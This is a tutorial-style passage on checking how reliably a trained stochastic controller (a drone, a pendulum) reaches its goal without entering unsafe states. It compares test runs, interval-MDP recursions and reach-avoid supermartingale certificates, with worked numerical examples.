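After training, the policy $\pi$ is fixed, and its success probability from state $s$ is $V^\pi_N(s)$. The learned value is only an estimate of this probability and can be far off. For the drifting car, the typical error was 0.24. The user therefore has to establish the success probability separately, by testing the policy, computing bounds from a model, or finding a certificate.

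### Why the learned value is not enough

A policy can be excellent even if its learned values are inaccurate, because the controller uses only their order to choose an action. Suppose two actions have true success probabilities of 0.70 and 0.65, and learned values of 0.95 and 0.90. The controller picks the right action, but both learned values are 0.25 too high.

Overestimates are common because the Q-learning update takes a maximum over estimated action values. Suppose two actions each succeed with probability 0.5, and each estimate is independently 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 0.55. With five such actions, the largest averages about 0.59. The update passes this error on to the values with one more step left, where another maximum may add to it.

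Discounting pushes the other way, which is why the discounted value in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* can be far below the true probability.

### Counting successes

The simplest check is to run the policy many times. Because of the deadline, every run ends within $N$ steps and either succeeds or fails. If the runs are independent and their starting states come from a fixed distribution, the number of successes in $m$ runs has a binomial distribution with an unknown success probability $\theta$.

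A policy with success probability $\theta = 0.99$ succeeds in all $m$ runs with probability $0.99^m$. This falls below 0.05 at $m = 299$, so 299 runs without failure support the claim that $\theta \ge 0.99$ at 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a policy with a success probability below 0.99 passes this test less than 5% of the time.

A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to support the same claim. The tester must choose between the two tests before the first run, because someone who starts again after every failure will eventually see 299 successes in a row from almost any decent policy. With $\theta = 0.985$, this takes about 6,000 runs on average.

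To estimate $\theta$ rather than test a claim about it, the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality. The observed success rate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat\theta - \theta| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2 e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 95% confidence, this gives $m = 4{,}612$. The inequality holds for every $\theta$, so it is conservative. If $\theta$ is near 0.95, about 460 runs give an interval of roughly the same width.

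These numbers depend on how reliable the policy has to be, but not on the number of state variables, the deadline or the size of the neural network. Supporting a success probability of at least $1 - x$ takes about $3/x$ runs without failure, so 99.9999% takes about three million runs.

### How a test can mislead

A policy's success probability may be lower in reality than in the simulator where it was tested. If the simulator's transition probabilities are within total variation distance 0.001 of the real ones and runs last 20 steps on average, the model-error bound from the previous section gives a difference of up to 0.02. Passing the 299-run test in this simulator therefore supports a real success probability of at least 97%. More simulated runs do not reduce the model error. Testing with real flights would avoid it, but a failed test could then involve a real trespass.

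Real flights may not be independent, though. If the tester makes all 299 flights on one calm afternoon, they share the same weather, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller performs on windy days.

A test result also applies only to the distribution of starting states used in the test. Suppose the policy always fails from 0.5% of those starting states and always succeeds from the rest. The claim that it succeeds at least 99% of the time is then true, and the policy passes the 299-run test with probability 0.22. But if the operator later moves the drone's base into the region where the policy fails, every flight will fail.

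Using the same runs to choose a policy and to check it is a subtler mistake. Suppose training produces 100 versions of a policy, each with a success probability of 0.985. Each version has a probability of 0.011 of passing the 299-run test, but if all 100 are tested independently, the probability that at least one passes is 0.67. The peak of a training curve, such as the 98% that Liu and colleagues took as confirmation of their lemma, has the same problem.

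The tester can easily remedy this by choosing the best version on one set of runs and testing only that version on fresh runs, or by dividing the permitted error of 5% by the number of versions. With 100 versions, this division means that each version needs 757 runs without failure instead of 299.

### The recursion for a fixed policy

With a known model, the backward recursion for a fixed policy gives its success probability directly. When the transition probabilities are known only within bounds, the recursion for interval MDPs gives a lower bound, and replacing its minimum with a maximum gives an upper bound. With $\Gamma(s)$ as the set of distributions that the bounds allow under the policy's action, the two recursions outside $G$ and $B$ are

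$$\underline V_n(s) = \min_{q \in \Gamma(s)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \underline V_{n-1}(s'), \qquad \overline V_n(s) = \max_{q \in \Gamma(s)} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, \overline V_{n-1}(s').$$

If the true distribution is always in $\Gamma(s)$, then $V^\pi_N(s)$ lies between $\underline V_N(s)$ and $\overline V_N(s)$. (For a time-dependent policy, $\Gamma$ also depends on $n$.)

The hovering drone makes cautious attempts until the last step and then gambles. Suppose a cautious attempt succeeds with probability between 0.28 and 0.32 and otherwise leaves the drone in place, while the gamble succeeds with probability between 0.55 and 0.65.

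| Steps left | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.55 = 0.676 | 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.65 = 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.676 = 0.767 | 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.762 = 0.838 |

A user can accept this policy if the requirement is 0.75 and reject it if the requirement is 0.85. If the requirement is 0.8, the user needs tighter bounds to decide.

If the bounds are estimated from data, they all hold at once with a stated confidence. Whether they hold does not depend on the policy, so the user can compare 100 policies on the same model and keep the best one without correcting for the selection. Ordinary test runs would need that correction. The recursion also gives a separate result for every starting state. But estimating a whole model is an indirect way to evaluate just one policy from one starting state.

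When the states are cells of a continuous space, a neural policy makes this harder because it may choose a different action at each point of a cell, so the program must bound the network's output over the whole cell. Interval bound propagation does this by passing ranges through the network one layer at a time. If $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $2x - y$ has an output between −1 and 2. The method is fast but does not track how quantities are related. If two units both compute $x$ and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Wide ranges for the action make $\Gamma(s)$ large and widen the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

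### Reach-avoid supermartingales

A certificate avoids computing the probability at all. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, look for a continuous function $C$ over the states that measures how much trouble the system is in. For a set $S_0$ of starting states and a required success probability $p < 1$, let $L = 1/(1-p)$. The function is a reach-avoid supermartingale if, for some $d > 0$,

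- $C(s) \ge 0$ for every state,
- $C(s) \le 1$ for every $s$ in $S_0$,
- $C(s) \ge L$ for every $s$ in $B$,
- $E[C(s')] \le C(s) - d$ for every $s$ outside $G$ with $C(s) \le L$, where $s'$ is the next state under the policy.

If such a function exists, the policy reaches $G$ before $B$ with probability at least $p$ from every state in $S_0$.

The proof resembles an argument about gambling. A player who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever holding 10 euros, since otherwise the player's expected holdings would exceed 1 euro. Similarly, $C$ starts at 1 or less and falls on average. The system cannot enter $B$ unless $C$ first reaches $L$, which happens with probability at most $1/L = 1 - p$. The system also cannot run forever without either reaching $G$ or bringing $C$ up to $L$, because $C$ would keep falling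 by $d$ per step on average and become negative. Therefore, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches $G$ without $C$ ever reaching $L$ on the way.

Suppose each attempt by the hovering drone ends on the pad with probability 0.3, ends in closed airspace with probability 0.01, and otherwise leaves the drone in place. Let $C$ be 0 on the pad, 1 while hovering and $L$ in closed airspace. The expected next value from hovering is $0.69 + 0.01L$, so $d = 0.31 - 0.01L$, which is positive when $L$ is below 31. The certificate therefore proves any $p$ below $1 - 1/31 \approx 0.968$, which equals the true probability of ever succeeding, $0.3/0.31$.

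#### Finding one with a neural network

Real systems need a more complicated $C$, and Žikelić and colleagues use a neural network for it. They first train the policy with PPO, with a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in the unsafe set. Then a loop alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner adjusts the networks for $C$ and the policy to satisfy the conditions at a finite set of states. The verifier tries to prove the conditions for all states. If its check fails at a state, the loop adds that state to the training set, refines the grid and starts again.

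The expected decrease is the hard part, because the verifier can only check it at grid points. Let $L_C$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy, that is, bounds on how fast each can change. If a state is within distance $\tau$ of a grid point, its value of $C$ differs by at most $L_C\tau$. The policy's action differs by at most $L_\pi\tau$, so the next state differs by at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$ for the same noise. It is therefore enough to show, at each grid point $\tilde s$ that the condition concerns,

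$$E[C(\tilde s')] < C(\tilde s) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_C\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

The certificate replaces the table of values, but verifying it still requires a grid. If all three constants are 1, then $K = 3$, and an average decrease of 0.01 requires a grid spacing of about 0.003. A region of side 10 then needs roughly 9 million grid points for two state variables and $7 \times 10^{20}$ for six.

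The experiments use a two-dimensional system with linear dynamics and limited control, an inverted pendulum with added noise, and a task in which an agent must get past two obstacles. Each network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and the loop runs for at most three hours. The table gives the highest success probability that the loop verified. The comparison method first looks for a certificate of reaching the target, then works out what that certificate implies about safety.

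| Task | Reach-avoid supermartingale | Reachability first, then safety |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 93.3% | 83.4% |
| Inverted pendulum | 92.1% | 47.9% |
| Collision avoidance | 90.4% | no result |

These are proven lower bounds, so the policies may do better. In a second experiment, PPO trained the policies for only 20 iterations instead of 100. The loop failed to verify any of the three when it had to keep them fixed. When it could also change the policy, it verified 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The search may miss a valid certificate, so a failure does not show that a policy is bad. But the result suggests that training a policy and its certificate together is easier than certifying a finished policy.

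### Adding a deadline to the certificate

The theorem has no deadline, but the decrease $d$ contains information about time. Stop a run when it enters $G$, when $C$ reaches $L$, or at step $N$, whichever comes first, and call this step $\tau_N$. Until then, $C$ falls by at least $d$ per step on average, so

$$E[C(s_{\tau_N})] + d\,E[\tau_N] \le 1.$$

Since $C$ is never negative, $E[\tau_N] \le 1/d$. A run that is still undecided at step $N$ has $\tau_N = N$, so at most a fraction $1/(dN)$ of runs can be late. At most a fraction $1-p$ reach the level $L$. Success within $N$ steps therefore has probability at least

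$$p - \frac{1}{dN}.$$

This bound is valid but counts the worst case twice. The two kinds of failure draw on the same budget. Let $x$ be the probability that $C$ reaches $L$ first and $y$ the probability of being late. In the first case $C$ ends at $L$ or more, so the inequality above gives

$$\frac{x}{1-p} + dN\,y \le 1.$$

The largest possible value of $x + y$ is then the larger of $1-p$ and $1/(dN)$, so success within $N$ steps has probability at least

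$$\min\Big\{\,p,\; 1 - \frac{1}{dN}\Big\}.$$

Once $N$ is at least $1/(d(1-p))$, the deadline costs nothing.

Even this bound is usually loose. Without closed airspace, each attempt in the example succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing. Setting $C = 1$ while hovering gives $d = 0.3$, and using the bound to prove that at most 1% of runs are late takes $N = 334$ steps. The probability of being late is actually $0.7^N$, so 13 steps are enough.

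These conditions do not allow a much better bound. Suppose $d = 0.01$, and the first step takes the drone straight to the pad with probability 0.901 and otherwise onto a detour of 1,000 steps, along which $C$ falls steadily from 10 to 0. The expected value after the first step is 0.99, as required. With a deadline of 1,000 steps, the drone is late with probability 0.099, just under the bound of 0.1.

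A stronger condition gives a much better result. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, describe a multiplicative version of the certificate, in which $C$ shrinks by a factor instead of an amount:

$$E[C(s')] \le \kappa\, C(s), \qquad \kappa < 1,$$

and $C$ is at least some positive number $c_{\min}$ outside $G$. The average of $C$ over the undecided runs, counting all others as 0, then shrinks by the factor $\kappa$ at every step. After $N$ steps it is at most $\kappa^N$. Each undecided run contributes at least $c_{\min}$, so the probability of being late is at most $\kappa^N / c_{\min}$, which falls exponentially with the deadline.

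The next table shows all three bounds for the drone with a 0.01 chance of trespass per attempt and a deadline of 40 steps. The true success probability is 0.968.

| $p$ | $d$ | $\kappa$ | $p - 1/(dN)$ | $\min\{p, 1 - 1/(dN)\}$ | $p - \kappa^N/c_{\min}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.781 | 0.881 | 0.900 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.941 |
| 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.543 | 0.583 | 0.876 |

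A certificate for a higher $p$ falls more slowly and so says less about time. The best choice of $p$ depends on the deadline.

Cao and colleagues also report that each version can be converted into the other. A certificate with decrease $d$ and level $L$ has $\kappa = 1 - d/L$ and $c_{\min} = d$. For the first row, this gives $\kappa = 0.979$, which yields no useful bound at 40 steps, so measuring $\kappa$ directly is better.

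The verifier of Žikelić and colleagues only has to show that some positive $d$ exists, and nothing in the loop makes $d$ large. If the smallest decrease is 0.0001, a certificate for $p = 0.9$ proves the full 0.9 only for deadlines of 100,000 steps or more. Someone who needs to guarantee a deadline should build a minimum $d$ or a maximum $\kappa$ into training.

### Very high probabilities

The level $L$ is 10 for $p = 0.9$ but a million for $p = 0.999999$. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) point out in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* that a higher $L$ requires a finer grid, because it raises the minimum Lipschitz constant $L_C$ of $C$. Between the starting states and the unsafe set, $C$ has to rise from at most 1 to at least $L$. If these sets are 10 metres apart, $L_C$ is at least 0.9 per metre for $p = 0.9$ and about 100,000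 per metre for $p = 0.999999$.

They have the network represent the logarithm of $C$ instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to $\ln L = 13.8$, so its Lipschitz constant can be as small as 1.4 per metre. They also compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants of neural networks, and refine the grid only where doing so could settle the check. With these changes they verify success probabilities of up to 99.9999%. Establishing the highest of these by testing would take three million runs without failure.

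Their condition on the logarithm $\ell = \ln C$ is

$$\ln E\big[e^{\ell(s')}\big] \le \ell(s) - \epsilon.$$

Taking exponentials turns this into the multiplicative condition with $\kappa = e^{-\epsilon}$. The certificates of Badings and colleagues therefore also give an exponential bound on lateness, even though their problem has no deadline.

### Certificates built for a deadline

Other certificates include the deadline from the start. Bai Xue's *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* uses a single function $v$ for all steps. In the simplest case, $v$ is at most 1 on $G$, at most 0 on $B$ and at most $M$ everywhere, and for some $\alpha > 1$ it satisfies $\alpha\, v(s) \le E[v(s')]$ outside both sets. The probability of success within $N$ steps from $s_0$ is then at least

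$$v(s_0) - \frac{M - v(s_0)}{\alpha^{N+1} - 1}.$$

Such a $v$ is never larger than the expected discounted reward for arrival with discount factor $1/\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ close to 1 allows a higher first term, but it also increases the second term, which accounts for the deadline. Suppose $M = 1$, $N = 50$ and $v(s_0) = 0.7$. With $\alpha = 1.06$ the second term is 0.016, but with $\alpha = 1.001$ it is 5.7 and the bound is useless.

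Xue tests this on a system with one variable $x$. Each step multiplies $x$ by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5. The system starts at −0.9 and must bring $|x|$ down to 0.6 within 50 steps without exceeding 1. In simulation it succeeds with probability 0.77. The lower bound is 0.16 with polynomials of degree 2 for $v$ and 0.61 with degree 20. A companion condition with reversed inequalities gives an upper bound of 0.84. The gap comes from the discount and the limits of what polynomials can represent. The deadline has little effect because the system stays undecided with probability at most 0.3 at each step, so almost every run ends within a few steps.

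An upper bound on the probability of success can prove that a policy is not good enough. In another of Xue's examples, a random walk reaches a narrow target within 30 steps with probability 0.013. The new condition gives an upper bound of 0.09, compared with 0.94 for an older one. The new bound is about seven times the true value, but it is low enough to reject the claim that the walk usually succeeds.

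The number $M$ is a problem when the state space is unbounded, because the only polynomials bounded both above and below on such a space are constants. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) shows that constants give only useless bounds, and replaces the conditions with ones that do not need $M$. For reach-avoid problems, its new lower bounds apply to continuous time.

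Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, instead use one function for each number of steps left. Apart from some slack terms, which can be absorbed into the functions, they ask for $H_0, \dots, H_N$ such that

- $H_n \le 1$ on $G$ and $H_n \le 0$ on $B$,
- $H_0 \le 0$ outside $G$,
- $H_n(s) \le E[H_{n-1}(s')]$ outside $G$ and $B$ for $n \ge 1$.

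These conditions are the backward recursion with "at most" in place of "equals". By induction, $H_n(s) \le V^\pi_n(s)$ for every $n$, so $H_N(s_0)$ is a lower bound on the success probability. The exact values satisfy the conditions, so the bound can be tight in principle, and any gap comes from restricting the $H_n$ to functions that a program can handle. For instance, a continuous function cannot jump from 1 to 0 at the edge of the target, as $V^\pi_0$ does. The conditions also suit policies that depend on the remaining time, such as the one that gambles on its last step.

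### How the search scales

Both Mazouz et al. and Xue use sum-of-squares programming to search for polynomial certificates. A polynomial that is a sum of squares, such as $x^2 - 2x + 2 = (x-1)^2 + 1^2$, is never negative. Finding such a decomposition is a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Each condition on a certificate requires some expression to be nonnegative on some set, so the software can search for the certificate and its proof together, without a grid. The dynamics must be polynomial or have a suitable approximation, which excludes most neural policies in their original form.

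The size of the problem still grows quickly with the number of state variables. A polynomial of degree 8 has 45 coefficients in two variables, 3,003 in six and 43,758 in ten. The number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a grid with 100 intervals per variable, but inserting the dynamics into the certificate can raise the degree.

Cao and colleagues compare the search methods on three systems with two state variables each and no deadline. The semidefinite programs took between 0.4 and 18 seconds. On the first system, the proven success probability rose from 0.15 with polynomials of degree 8 to 0.5 with degree 10 and 0.65 with degree 16. A neural search with a learner and a verifier found no certificate for two of the three systems. On the third, one neural search ran for 367 seconds, while every semidefinite program finished within a second. These results are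 weak evidence against neural certificates in general, because the networks had only two layers of 4 or 8 units and the search stopped after 10 rounds.

The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues assume that the system never leaves the region where $C$ is defined. Gaussian gusts can push a drone out of any bounded region, so the conditions then need an extra clause that sets $C$ to at least $L$ outside it. Some older conditions require that the system can stay safe forever. A drone fails this requirement if gusts will eventually push it out of a bounded safe set, even if it nearly always lands first. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (2024) derives conditions that relax the recursion and avoid both problems. Under these conditions, a certificate is guaranteed to exist for a single starting state and any $p$ strictly below the true success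 probability, but it may not be a low-degree polynomial or a small network.

Neural certificates remain the main option for neural policies and for dynamics with trigonometric functions. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends them to continuous time, verifies them with interval bound propagation, and demonstrates the method on a noisy pendulum with a neural controller. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains the certificate and the controller together for such systems. Changing the system normally invalidates a certificate, and *VeRecycle* (2025) studies how much of the old guarantee the user can keep without starting again.

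### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes | What it proves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | Independent runs under the conditions of use | A bound on the average success rate, at a chosen confidence | About $3/x$ runs to show a failure rate below $x$ |
| Recursion for the fixed policy | Correct bounds on all transition probabilities | Lower and upper bounds for every state and every remaining time | The number of cells, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables |
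| Certificate | A correct model, with known Lipschitz constants or polynomial dynamics | A lower bound for every state in the starting set | The search for the certificate and the grid or polynomials needed to verify it |

For a system with many state variables, test runs are often the only feasible way to check a controller. They are adequate for a delivery company that can accept one failed flight in a hundred and whose flights resemble its tests, but not for a requirement of at most one failure in a million, or one that must hold from every starting state. A certificate can show that a controller meets such a requirement, but only if the model is accurate to the same standard. If a gust outside the model occurs once in a thousand flights, proving a 99.9999% success rate in the model does not show that real flights will succeed that often.

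The methods work well together because test runs on the real system can expose a wrong model. Suppose a certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.9, but the drone succeeds in only 80 of 100 real flights. If the model were right and the flights independent, the probability of 80 or fewer successes would be at most 0.2%, so the user should distrust the model despite the valid proof. With 88 successes, the flights would give no reason to doubt the model, but they would not confirm that the success probability is at least 0.9.
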